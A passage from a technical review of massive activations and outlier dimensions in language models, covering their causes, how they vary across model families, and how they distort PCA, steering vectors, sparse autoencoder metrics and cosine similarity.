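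A head's attention weights must sum to 1 even if no token is relevant, so many heads put the surplus on a token with massive activations. That token becomes an attention sink, meaning it receives much of the attention regardless of its meaning. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that sinks add almost the same vector at every position, like a bias term. *Quantizable Transformers* (2023) had already described BERT heads that use outliers to leave the residual stream nearly unchanged.

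If massive activations serve as constants, replacing them with their average should not hurt the model. Sun, Chen and colleagues tested this on LLaMA2-13B. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, stayed at 4.88 when they set the values to their means and rose to 5,729 when they set them to zero.

### Rival accounts of the amplification

Two other 2026 papers also attribute the extreme values to an early MLP, but they explain the mechanism differently. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts more emphasis on the normalization just before the MLP. RMSNorm has a learned scale for each coordinate, and at layer 7 of Qwen3-4B the first token's activation is concentrated in coordinates with large scales. Its normalized activation is therefore much longer than those of other tokens before the MLP amplifies it further. The paper concludes that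 the MLP generates the massive activation and the scales regulate its size.

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, trace the trigger for massive activations to a single coordinate of the MLP's input. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, coordinate 894 was 8.8 at the first token, and no other coordinate exceeded 2 in absolute value. They then fed the MLP random vectors. Massive activations appeared when they moved a vector's largest number into coordinate 894, but not when they moved it into coordinate 0 or 1742. Five other models, with up to 32 billion parameters, each have such a coordinate at a different index.

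Mao and colleagues also dispute the derivation in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, which assumes that SiLU leaves its input nearly unchanged at these tokens. If it did, the cosine similarity between input and output and the ratio of their lengths would both be near 1. Of six models, only LLaMA-2-7B approximately met this condition, with a cosine of 0.97 and a length ratio of 0.81. The corresponding values were 0.23 and 0.16 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, and 0.30 and 0.12 for QwQ-32B.

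The objection is right for the Qwen models, where SiLU clearly blocks most of its input. The count of one in six is less certain, because DeepSeek-R1-8B scored 0.92 and 0.77, close to LLaMA-2-7B, and Mao and colleagues give no cutoff. More importantly, they prove without the assumption that when one input coordinate $z$ is large, the output approaches $z^2$ times a fixed vector. This happens because SiLU passes the hidden units that $z$ pushes up and suppresses the rest. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, one column of $W_{\text{down}}$ accounts for nearly all of that vector.

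However, their evidence for a single trigger has a gap. They overwrote coordinate 894 at the first token and measured how much attention the token received in the next layer. The share stayed near its usual 0.89 for every value from 25 down to −2.5, including zero. It fell to 0.46 only at −7.5 and below, where the massive activations disappeared. So lowering the coordinate far enough can weaken the sink, but the sink doesn't require a large positive value. None of the three papers explains why a particular coordinate takes on this role during training.

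### Why single coordinates

Extreme values in single coordinates are odd. Layers read from and write to the residual stream through matrices, so rotating the whole space and adjusting the matrices to match would give the same model with different coordinates. A large feature should therefore point in an arbitrary direction and spread over all $d$ coordinates, with a component of about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of its length in each.

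Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, turned this argument into a test. Kurtosis measures how heavy the tails of a set of numbers are:

$$\kappa = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(x_k - \bar{x})^4\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(x_k - \bar{x})^2\big]^2}$$

Both averages and $\bar{x}$ are over the coordinates of a single activation. If features point in random directions, the coordinates are roughly normally distributed and $\kappa$ is about 3. In a model with 200 million parameters, $\kappa$ was far higher, but it fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation of the same activations.

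Elhage and colleagues then looked for the part of the model that singles out coordinates. They replaced LayerNorm with a version that works the same in any rotated space, and the outliers remained. They also considered limited numerical precision, but rotating a trained model barely changed its loss. Finally, they trained a model with a fixed random rotation between the residual stream and every layer. It performed as well as before, and its residual stream had a kurtosis of 3, but the heavy tails reappeared in the coordinates inside the layers. That model still had outliers, but a coordinate-by-coordinate search of its residual stream would have missed them because they didn't lie along single coordinates there.

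The remaining candidate was Adam, the standard training algorithm, which rescales each parameter's update by the typical size of that parameter's gradient. Elhage and colleagues blamed it only tentatively, since they hadn't tried another optimizer. Kaul and colleagues compared optimizers on a GPT-2 model with 130 million parameters. The kurtosis was 140 with Adam and 3.2 with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which doesn't rescale, but SGD took eight times as many steps and still gave a worse model. Their own optimizer, OrthoAdam, rotates each gradient with a fixed random matrix, applies Adam's rescaling, and rotates the update back. It reached a kurtosis of 3.0 with about the same perplexity as Adam.

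Adam is not the only source of outlier dimensions. OrthoAdam worked only when RMSNorm had one learned scale for all coordinates; with a separate scale for each, kurtosis was 381. Elhage and colleagues had ruled out LayerNorm as the cause because outliers persisted without its dependence on coordinates, but they still trained with Adam. Either Adam or per-coordinate scaling may be enough on its own to produce outliers.

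Chance largely determines which coordinates become extreme. McClendon and colleagues compared three training runs of Pythia-410M that differed only in the random seed, and no two shared any of their three largest coordinates. In the run they followed closely, the set of largest coordinates had settled by about step 4,000 of 143,000. Researchers therefore can't reuse one model's list of outlier coordinates for another, even if the architecture and data are identical.

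McClendon and colleagues also studied why the values grow so large. During training, the first token receives a gradient from every later token that attends to it, and normalization divides that gradient by the first token's root mean square. A large activation therefore reduces the accumulated gradient that reaches the token. Weight decay, which steadily shrinks the parameters, limits this growth, and the peak value scaled roughly as one over the square root of the decay coefficient. These controlled runs used a model with only 51 million parameters.

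### Differences between model families

In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) repeated the zeroing test on a wide range of models. The table shows perplexity on WikiText for some of them.

| Model | Unedited | Massive activations set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | about 26 million |
| OLMo-7B | 7.14 | 15,550 |
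| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 110 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 6.88 | 172 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 6.08 | 6.23 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 5.76 | None found |

Models from the same family can behave in opposite ways, as the two Gemma 3 models do. Owen and colleagues found nothing that reliably predicts which massive activations a model depends on. They also report that Gemma 3's activations exceed 65,536, too large for the 16-bit number format float16.

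Comparisons of activation size between models can depend on which tokens are measured. Li and Subramani measured a maximum of about 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. Yet Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that 99.77% of Llama 3 8B's vocabulary produces massive activations when placed first. The results probably differ because Li and Subramani recorded activations at words in the sentence. Llama models usually put a special start token before the text, which would carry the extreme values, whereas in Qwen models the first word carries them.

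### Training changes that remove them

OrthoAdam is the most direct fix, but Kaul and colleagues also had to change the softmax, the function that turns attention scores into weights. They added 1 to its denominator so that a head's weights can sum to less than 1. In a GPT-2 model with 1.4 billion parameters, the two changes (along with the single-scale RMSNorm) cut the first token's kurtosis from 1,657 to 3.1 and its largest value from about 56,800 to 182. Perplexity was 13.3 instead of 13.4. With OrthoAdam but not the new softmax, a smaller model's kurtosis was still 323.

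Sun, Chen and colleagues gave each attention head in a small GPT-2 an extra learned key and value as a bias term. Massive activations disappeared and performance stayed the same. Owen and colleagues tried this in a Llama-style model with a billion parameters and concluded that whether it works depends on the model.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7B models from scratch, changing one setting at a time. The sink ratio in the table measures how common attention sinks are.

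| Change | Largest value | Sink ratio | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,818 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| No weight decay | 12,275 | 33.8% | 10.4 |
| Extra normalization of each block's output | 520 | 44.7% | 9.8 |
| DynamicTanh instead of RMSNorm | 153 | 61.0% | 10.0 |
| Gate on each attention head | 186 | 6.4% | 10.1 |
| Loss computed only from position 1,024 on | 38,470 | 13.0% | 10.1 |

Massive activations and attention sinks can occur without each other. DynamicTanh, which squashes each coordinate separately, removes the extreme values but leaves more sinks, while training only on long contexts does the reverse. In ordinary models, the two tend to appear together. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) reports that massive activations appear two layers before the sink in GPT-2, one layer before it in Pythia, and at the same layer in Llama.

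The gate in the table multiplies a head's output by a factor computed from the current activation, so the model can switch a head off without a sink. A gate fixed for all inputs left values of about 1,900. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) finds that gating also suppresses massive activations in Pythia-410M and Qwen-1B, and argues that the gate weakens the gradients that accumulate at the first token. The gate's placement also seems to matter. In an experiment quoted in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), a gate after the value projection cut the largest activation from 1,053 to 125, but the first token still received 0.297 of the attention.

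Newer designs can also make massive activations harder to find. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) examines models that replace most attention layers with linear attention, which takes less compute. In these models, the token with the largest value changes more often from one layer to the next, so a researcher who finds that token at one layer and excludes it at every layer may miss others.

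## What they do to principal components

PC1, the first direction found by principal component analysis (PCA), can miss the concept if the activations share an offset and the researcher doesn't center them. A few extreme values can cause the same problem with or without centering.

### PCA without centering

Let $m$ be the mean of the activations under analysis, which equals the shared offset $b$ if they come from ordinary text, and let $\Sigma$ be their covariance. Without centering, PC1 is the unit vector $u$ with the largest average squared projection:

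$$\mathbb{E}\big[(u \cdot x)^2\big] = u^\top \Sigma\, u + (u \cdot m)^2$$

Without centering, PCA decomposes $\Sigma + m m^\top$ instead of $\Sigma$. It scores a unit direction $u$ by $u^\top \Sigma\, u + (u \cdot m)^2$, which is the variance along $u$ plus a term from the mean. The mean term is largest, at $\|m\|^2$, when $u$ points along $m$, and it is zero for a concept direction perpendicular to $m$. The mean direction therefore outranks such a concept when $\|m\|^2$ exceeds the variance along the concept.

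*Large Signal Libraries* (2026), a finance paper, shows that the mean direction is PC1 exactly when $\Sigma m$ is parallel to $m$ and no direction perpendicular to $m$ has a larger average squared projection. If the spread is the same in all perpendicular directions, the mean is PC1 as soon as it holds more than $1/d$ of the total squared length, where $d$ is the number of coordinates. With 4,096 coordinates that is 0.02%. Real activations are much less even, so the mean needs a larger share, but it can often be large enough. In Phi-2 the mean is 0.33 to 0.44 times as long as a typical activation, which gives it roughly 11% to 19% of the squared length, and a concept would need more variance than that to be PC1 instead.

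If $\Sigma m$ is not parallel to $m$, PC1 is a blend of the mean and the directions of high variance. *PCA, SVD, and Centering of Data* (2023) calls it a folk theorem that PC1 points almost exactly along the mean when the mean is long, and *An eigenanalysis of data centering in machine learning* (2014) proves a lower bound on how closely PC1 and the mean align.

In the toy example, suppose the first coordinate is 4 in every positive example and 2 in every negative one. The variances of the three coordinates are then 1, 0 and 25, and the mean $(3, 10, 0)$ has a squared length of 109. Uncentered PC1 is $(0.29, 0.96, 0)$, almost exactly the direction of the mean. Its cosine with the concept is about 0.29, and this overlap comes only from the 3 in the mean's first coordinate. The component that best matches the concept, with a cosine of 0.96, comes last and accounts for 0.7% of the total squared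 length.

Uncentered PCA also can't distinguish an offset from an outlier dimension. Uncentered PC1 accounts for about 71% of the squared length in both made-up clouds, the off-center A and the high-variance B, and only centering distinguishes them.

### PCA after centering

Centering the toy example subtracts $(3, 10, 0)$, so the constant second coordinate becomes zero. PC1 is now the unrelated third coordinate, which holds 25/26 of the variance and has a cosine of zero with the concept. The concept is PC2, with 1/26 (3.8%) of the variance. Centering removes the error from the offset, which had hidden the error from the outlier dimension.

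Two classes of equal size whose centers are a distance $g$ apart contribute $g^2/4$ to the variance along the line between them. In the toy example $g$ is 2, and it would have to exceed 10 for the concept to become PC1. Unequal classes contribute less, only $0.09\,g^2$ if a tenth of the examples are positive. Standardization, which divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, can shrink a single oversized coordinate before PCA, but it gives PCA no information about which direction is the concept.

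PC1 can still work well when the researcher has already averaged out most of the unrelated variation. This is probably why PC1 came close to the difference of means for Lu and colleagues, who used one average activation per character. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) found a much worse match. The cosine similarity with the difference of means was 0.856 for a logistic-regression probe, 0.799 for a support vector machine and 0.287 for PC1. They also fine-tuned models to report when someone adds a concept vector to their activations. These models detected difference-of-means vectors 89% of the time and PC1 vectors of the same length 1% of the time.

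### Centering the differences between pairs

*Dialz* (2025), a Python toolkit, computes steering vectors with PCA by default and offers the mean difference as an option. The PCA methods in such toolkits often work on differences within pairs, $\delta_i = x_i^+ - x_i^-$. The mean of the $\delta_i$ is the difference of means, so centering them before PCA removes the concept.

*A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) analyzes the ideal case, in which every pair differs by the same vector. Averaging the differences recovers that vector exactly, but PC1 of the differences is undefined because they have no variance.

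Real pairs vary, and the effect of centering depends on how they vary. The table uses pairs formed from the toy example. In a well-matched pair, the difference between the two values of the third coordinate has a standard deviation of 1. In a poorly matched pair, the two values are independent, so their difference has a standard deviation of about 7.

| Pairs | Gap in the concept | PC1 of uncentered differences | PC1 of centered differences |
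|---|---|---|---|
| Well matched | Always 2 | Concept (80% of squared length) | Third coordinate (all the variance) |
| Well matched | Average 2, standard deviation 1.5 | Concept (86%) | Concept (69%) |
| Poorly matched | Always 2 | Third coordinate (93%) | Third coordinate (all the variance) |

Centering removes only the average gap, so the concept remains if it is much stronger in some pairs than in others. This may help explain why PCA on differences can do well in practice. It was the strongest steering method in the main comparison in *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026). In the same paper, deleting this PCA direction from steering vectors that average over both prompt and answer lowered the steering success rate by 8 to 22 percentage points. So PC1 of the differences did contain something the model uses, at least in those experiments.

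Randomly flipping the signs of the differences before PCA keeps centering from removing most of the concept. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) multiplies each difference by $+1$ or $-1$ at random, a variant of the alternating flips in *Representation Engineering*. *Covariance matrix preparation for quantum principal component analysis* (2022) points out that PCA without centering is the same as ordinary PCA on a symmetrized data set, one that contains $-x$ for every $x$. The mean of such a set is zero, so centering doesn't change it. Random flips approximate this symmetry. With $n$ pairs, they leave a mean about $1/\sqrt{n}$ as long as the original, so centering removes only about $1/n$ of the concept's squared length.

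*EasySteer* (2025), another steering framework, includes a method that makes the symmetry exact by subtracting each pair's midpoint from both members, which leaves $+\delta_i/2$ and $-\delta_i/2$. *EasySteer*'s other method applies PCA directly to the differences, which is safe only if the PCA routine doesn't center its input. Many routines do, including scikit-learn's.

*EasySteer* then chooses the sign of PC1 by checking whether positive or negative examples have the higher average projection. The gap between those two averages equals the dot product of PC1 with the difference of means. If centering has removed the concept, the gap will often be close to zero, so its size is worth checking as well as its sign.

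### One very long activation

Massive activations raise the mean and the variance at the same time. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved what a single extreme token does to the uncentered activations of one prompt. Let $x_0$ be the first token's activation and $x_1, x_2, \dots$ the others. The share of the total squared length that lies along the top direction is at least

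$$\frac{c + \alpha}{c + 1}, \qquad c = \frac{\|x_0\|^2}{\sum_{i \geq 1} \|x_i\|^2}$$

Here $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how closely the other activations line up with $x_0$. The bound holds because the top direction must capture at least as much squared length as the direction of $x_0$, which captures all of $\|x_0\|^2$ and a fraction $\alpha$ of the rest. Even with $\alpha = 0$, if the first token's activation is 100 times as long as each of 999 others, the top direction captures at least 90.9% of the total squared length. If it is 1,000 times as long, the top direction captures at least 99.9%.

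The bound was loose in the early layers of Pythia-410M and almost exact in the middle ones, where the first token dominates. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues then tested whether the long token causes the activations to concentrate along one direction. In LLaMA3-8B, they removed what the first layer's MLP adds to the first token, and its length stayed within a factor of two of the other tokens' lengths. The entropy of the activations' spread over directions, which is zero when they all lie on one line, stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of dropping to 0.02. The theorem assumes one extreme token, but with several extreme tokens the activations would still lie close to a space of only a few dimensions.

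Centering hardly helps against such tokens. Suppose a fraction $p$ of tokens share a huge vector $g$, and the others have almost nothing in that direction. The average squared projection on the direction of $g$ is about $p\|g\|^2$. The mean is about $p\,g$, so centering subtracts only about $p^2\|g\|^2$, a fraction $p$ of the total. Centering therefore removes all of an offset that every token shares ($p = 1$), but only about 1% of the total if 1% of tokens carry $g$.

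The centered PC1 and the mean then both point roughly along $g$. *PCA, SVD, and Centering of Data* proves that if they are exactly parallel, centering does not change PC1's direction. Centering still changes how much squared length PC1 holds. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found that the centered PC1 and the mean were nearly parallel in Pythia-1.4B, with a cosine of 0.949.

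### PC1 in the middle layers

Delisle and Tan centered the activations of ten models, from Pythia-70M to Llama-3.1-70B, and found that PC1 held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers. Training produces this dominance. In an untrained Pythia-160M, PC1 holds about 4% to 5% of the variance at every layer. In the trained model, its share is 10% after the first layer, 59% after the third and 93% after the fourth. It stays near that level through the middle layers and is 6% after the final normalization.

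A simple remedy is to leave out the first token of each text, where massive activations usually occur. The table shows how PC1's share changes on texts of up to 128 tokens. The last column also leaves out special tokens, such as the marker some models place before the text.

| Model | All tokens | Without first token | Without first and special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
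| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no start marker | 98.2% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |

Dropping the first token works for GPT-2 and for Llama with its start marker, where the share falls from 97% to 3%. It does almost nothing in Pythia and Qwen, probably because later tokens in these models also have extreme values, as periods and newlines do in LLaMA2-7B. It also does almost nothing in Llama without the start marker, so the method can stop working when the input format changes.

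Filtering by length is more reliable. In Qwen3-8B, Delisle and Tan removed every activation more than five times as long as the median. This discarded about 0.8% of tokens and cut PC1's share of the variance from 99.7% to 2.9% at an early layer and from 99.1% to 2.5% at a middle one.

PC1 holds nearly all the variance in these models but little of the information a concept researcher wants. In Pythia-1.4B, a token's position along PC1 has a correlation above 0.999 with the length of its activation. Delisle and Tan also trained classifiers for sentiment, news topic and emotion on that model's activations, averaged over each text. Their average accuracy was 83.89% with the full activation, 83.87% without PC1, and 38.71% with PC1 alone, which is close to guessing. Li and Subramani found a similar pattern for grammar. Linear probes for English features such as plural and past tense had an accuracy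 of about 0.9 or more at all depths, even where a few components dominate.

The models depend on PC1, however. When Delisle and Tan replaced each token's PC1 value with the average over all tokens, the average next-token prediction loss rose from 2.60 to 4.61 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 2.58 to 8.44 in Qwen-2.5-7B. Doing the same along random directions changed the loss by less than 0.01. In Llama, replacing the value with the average for the same position in the text left the loss at 2.60, so the PC1 value matters there mainly because it marks the first token. In Qwen, replacing it with the position average gave a loss of 4.44, so position explains only part of the effect.

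### How PC1 distorts sparse autoencoder scores

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a long list of directions, called features, and rebuilds each activation as a weighted sum of a few of them. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to one concept, so the autoencoder is another way to estimate concept directions, without labeled examples. The autoencoders in Delisle and Tan's main experiments have four times as many features as the activation has coordinates, and use at most 64 features per token.

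The usual quality score is the share of variance that the rebuilt activations explain. Let $w_1$ be PC1's share of the variance. The unexplained fraction $E$ is then a weighted average of the unexplained fractions along PC1 and in all other directions:

$$E = w_1 E_{\text{PC1}} + (1 - w_1)\, E_{\text{rest}}$$

PC1 is a single direction with a very strong signal, so the autoencoder reproduces it almost perfectly and $E_{\text{PC1}}$ is close to zero. Therefore $E_{\text{rest}} \approx E / (1 - w_1)$. When $w_1$ is 99.9%, $E$ understates the error on everything else by a factor of about 1,000. The last column of the table comes from autoencoders that Delisle and Tan trained with PC1 removed.

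| Model | PC1's share of variance | Unexplained overall | Unexplained outside PC1 | Unexplained outside PC1, trained without PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% | 13.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% | 24.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% | 21.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.7% | 21.7% | 21.5% |

The Qwen autoencoder appears to explain 99.96% of the variance, but it misses a third of the variance outside PC1. It leaves less than a hundredth as much of the total variance unexplained as Gemma's does, yet it reproduces the useful part of the activation less well. Many published autoencoders avoid most of this problem. In three collections, for Gemma 2, Llama and GPT-2, the unexplained fraction outside PC1 was typically only 1.02 to 1.05 times the overall unexplained fraction. The GPT-2 autoencoders rescale every activation to the same length, and the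 other two collections exclude start markers. For Gemma Scope 2, the unexplained fraction outside PC1 was 2.1 times the overall one.

PC1 also distorts the ranking of features by importance. To rank them, researchers delete one feature at a time from the rebuilt activation and record how much the model's loss rises. In GPT-2, most of the top-ranked features did not reappear when researchers retrained the autoencoder from a different random start, though one would expect the most important features to do so. Of the top 50, 47 did not reappear, compared with about 27 of 50 random features.

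The reason is that a line can be rebuilt in infinitely many ways. Let $v$ be the PC1 direction and $u$ any unit vector perpendicular to it. The autoencoder can use the single feature $v$, or it can use the pair

$$d_\pm = \cos\theta\; v \pm \sin\theta\; u$$

Equal amounts of the two features add up to a multiple of $v$, because their sideways parts cancel. Every choice of $u$ works equally well, so each training run can produce a different pair, or in practice dozens of such features. Deleting one member of a pair leaves the other's sideways part uncancelled. If each feature is 60 degrees from $v$, this causes as much squared error as deleting both. Such a feature therefore looks important even though it has no meaning on its own.

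Delisle and Tan tested this by deleting only the part of each top feature perpendicular to PC1, which leaves the reconstruction of PC1 intact. This deletion reproduced 88% to 100% of the rise in loss in four models. They also added a penalty on the total size of the feature weights, which is larger for slanted pairs than for a single aligned feature. With this penalty, the share of top-50 features in GPT-2 that reappeared in another run rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in reconstruction error.

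### Training with PC1 removed

Their main correction, which they call bypass, leaves the language model unchanged. They center each activation, subtract its PC1 part and train the autoencoder on what remains. Before the autoencoder's output goes back into the model, they add back the PC1 part and the mean, so the model keeps the signal it depends on.

In the models where the important features had been unstable, the correction raised the share of the top 50 that reappeared in another run from between 4% and 39.5% to between 73% and 99.5%. Removing one component was enough. In Pythia-160M, it raised the share from 4% to 86%, while removing 50 components raised it to 84%. For an existing autoencoder, excluding from the ranking all features whose squared cosine with PC1 is at least 0.01 gives a similar improvement without retraining. This excludes less than 4% of the features, and 77.5% to 96%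 of the new top 50 then reappear.

Bypass improves reconstruction by a large amount only in Qwen-2.5-7B, where the unexplained fraction outside PC1 fell by 33.9%. In that model, replacing the activations with the autoencoder's output also did 44% less damage to predictions. In the other models, the unexplained fraction fell by 0.8% to 4.9%. Some of the gain comes from storing an extra number per token, because bypass keeps the PC1 value in addition to the 64 features. With 63 features plus PC1, three of the four models tested kept 68% to 80% of the gain, and Qwen kept 99%.

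In some models, the corrected ranking also finds better features for steering. Delisle and Tan chose five features from each top 50 and edited them to make the model switch between "is" and "are" when the subject of a sentence changes. In Pythia-1.4B, editing features from the original ranking never worked, while editing those from the filtered ranking worked in 31.9% of cases and those from bypass in 37.5%. In GPT-2 and Qwen, the success rate rose from zero to less than 10%. In Gemma-2-2B, where PC1 is less dominant, it stayed at 64% to 65% throughout.

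Bypass does not make autoencoders reliable in general. Only 44% to 68% of all features reappear in another run, with or without it. The accuracy of classifiers that use 20 features changes by less than one percentage point on average. Bypass made automatic text descriptions of the top features less accurate on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, but more accurate on GPT-2, Qwen and the Pythia models.

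## What they do to cosine comparisons

Researchers use the cosine to compare activations, for instance to check whether a model represents two words similarly, and to compare concept directions, for instance to check whether negation points the same way in French and English. A shared offset inflates the cosine between two activations but cancels out of a concept direction computed as a difference of means. Outlier dimensions can distort both comparisons.

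### Cosines between activations

Take two activations $x$ and $y$ at random from a set with mean $m$ and covariance $\Sigma$. Their deviations from the mean average out of the dot product, so if the lengths don't vary much, the mean cosine is roughly the mean's share of the average squared length:

$$\mathbb{E}\cos(x, y) \approx q = \frac{\|m\|^2}{\|m\|^2 + \operatorname{tr}\Sigma}$$

In the toy example, $\|m\|^2$ is 109 and the total variance is 26, so $q$ is about 0.81.

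Similar algebra works for a particular pair. Let $\rho$ be the cosine between the deviations $x - m$ and $y - m$, and suppose that these deviations are equally long and perpendicular to $m$. Then

$$\cos(x, y) = q + (1 - q)\,\rho$$

With $q = 0.75$, two activations with unrelated deviations have a cosine of 0.75, which would usually suggest strong similarity, and two with exactly opposite deviations still have a cosine of 0.5. The cosine increases linearly with $\rho$, so the offset doesn't change how pairs rank and mainly misleads people who interpret the absolute value.

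*From Associations to Activations* (2026) predicted the cosines between words' activations from features that included the model's behavior. At the best layer, centering the activations modestly raised the average share of variance explained, from 0.665 to 0.691.

Averaging makes the problem worse, because it shrinks the unrelated variation and leaves the offset. The toy class means are $(4, 10, 0)$ and $(2, 10, 0)$, and their cosine is

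$$\frac{4 \cdot 2 + 10 \cdot 10}{\sqrt{116}\,\sqrt{104}} \approx 0.98$$

After centering, the class means are $(1, 0, 0)$ and $(-1, 0, 0)$, with a cosine of $-1$. Neither this cosine nor the 0.98 before centering is a good measure of how much the classes differ. The 0.98 comes almost entirely from the constant 10. The $-1$ is guaranteed, since the means of any two groups point in opposite directions after centering on their joint mean, even if examples were assigned to the groups at random. With $k$ groups whose centered means are about equally long, the average cosine between them is $-1/(k-1)$. That is negligible for the 171 emotions of Sofroniew and colleagues (−0.006) but not for a handful of concepts.

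The same effect shows up in real models. Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, studied three models that generate both text and images with one set of weights. They measured the mean cosine between random activations at the middle layers, then measured it again after rescaling every activation to length 1 and subtracting the midpoint between the average text activation and the average image activation. The rescaling matters because text activations are about 19 times as long as image activations in Emu3.5 and about 3 times as long in Liquid.

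| Random pair | Activations | UniAR | Emu3.5 | Liquid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two texts | Raw | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| Two texts | Centered | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Two images | Raw | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Two images | Centered | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| An image and a text | Raw | 0.65 | 0.17 | 0.42 |
| An image and a text | Centered | −0.17 | −0.16 | −0.08 |

In UniAR, a random image and a random sentence have a raw cosine of 0.65 and a centered cosine of −0.17. Neither value reflects their content, and the negative one doesn't mean that their content is opposite. Subtracting the midpoint puts the two group means at $+g/2$ and $-g/2$, where $g$ is the gap between them. Pairs from the same group then have an average cosine of about $\|g\|^2/4$ divided by the average squared length that remains, and pairs from different groups have the negative of that value. The raw UniAR cosines, which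 average 0.75 and 0.74 within the two groups and 0.65 between them, imply $\|g\|^2 = 0.75 + 0.74 - 2 \times 0.65 = 0.19$ and a remaining squared length of about 0.30, which gives ±0.16. So the centered cosines measure how far apart text and images lie, which can already be computed from the raw cosines.

### Outlier dimensions in the cosine

In the formula with $q$ and $\rho$, if one coordinate varies much more than the others, $\rho$ depends mostly on that coordinate. In the toy example, the third coordinate is unrelated to the concept, but the cosine between two centered activations is near $+1$ or $-1$ depending mainly on whether their third coordinates have the same sign.

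Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, showed how extreme this gets in language models, and called the coordinates responsible rogue dimensions. They used the fact that a cosine is a sum with one term per coordinate:

$$\cos(x, y) = \sum_i \frac{x_i\, y_i}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}$$

Averaging each term over many random pairs gives each coordinate's contribution to the mean cosine. They did this for 500,000 pairs of Wikipedia tokens in GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, which all have 768 coordinates and 12 layers.

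A coordinate whose value is nearly the same for every token can contribute a lot to the mean cosine without affecting which pairs look similar. So they also recomputed every cosine without the top coordinates and correlated the results with the original cosines. The last two columns show the squared correlation. A value of 1 means the omitted coordinates made no difference to which pairs looked more similar, and a value near 0 means they almost entirely determined it.

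| Model and layer | Mean cosine | Share from top coordinate | Share from top three | Squared correlation without top coordinate | Squared correlation without top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 97.2% | 0.819 | 0.232 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 88.9% | 0.046 | 0.048 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66.3% | 94.5% | 0.566 | 0.301 |
| XLNet, layer 12 | 0.884 | 97.3% | 97.8% | 0.028 | 0.024 |

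In XLNet's last layer, one of the 768 coordinates almost entirely determines the cosine. That coordinate averages 180, while the others average about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. Euclidean distance has the same weakness. In older static word vectors, no coordinate contributed more than about a tenth of the mean cosine, and removing the largest contributor left the comparisons almost unchanged.

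GPT-2's layer 11 shows why both measurements are necessary. Its top coordinate supplies 27.5% of the mean cosine, but cosines computed with and without it have a squared correlation of 0.967, so it mostly adds a constant. The made-up cloud B, which has a mean of zero and one high-variance coordinate, is the reverse case. Its mean cosine is zero, but the typical (root-mean-square) size of a cosine between random pairs is about 0.5, compared with 0.03 if all 1,000 coordinates varied equally.

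The values of the rogue dimensions depend heavily on whether a token is a period or comes first in the text, which matters little for a study of meaning. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, pairs of first tokens have a mean cosine above 0.99, while other pairs average 0.623 in GPT-2 and 0.564 in RoBERTa. Massive activations in newer models also occur at first tokens and periods.

Timkey and van Schijndel then tested whether the models' predictions depend on these coordinates as much as the cosine does. They set one coordinate at a time to zero in the last four layers and measured the KL divergence between the original and new predictions, averaged over 10,000 predictions. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the coordinates that dominate the cosine barely changed the predictions. The mismatch was smaller in BERT, where removing these coordinates often changed the predictions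 more than removing ordinary ones, though not in proportion to their share of the cosine.

This result covers late layers of small models, a narrower scope than the paper's title suggests. LLaMA2-13B, by contrast, can hardly predict text without its few massive activations. A coordinate's contribution to the cosine and its importance to the model are separate quantities, so a researcher has to measure both.

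### Agreement with human judgments

If rogue dimensions merely hide information, correcting for them should make cosines more meaningful. Timkey and van Schijndel tested this on four datasets of word pairs, 4,577 pairs in total, that people had rated for how similar or related the two words are. They averaged each word's activations over 200 to 500 sentences and checked how well the cosines between these averages matched the ratings.

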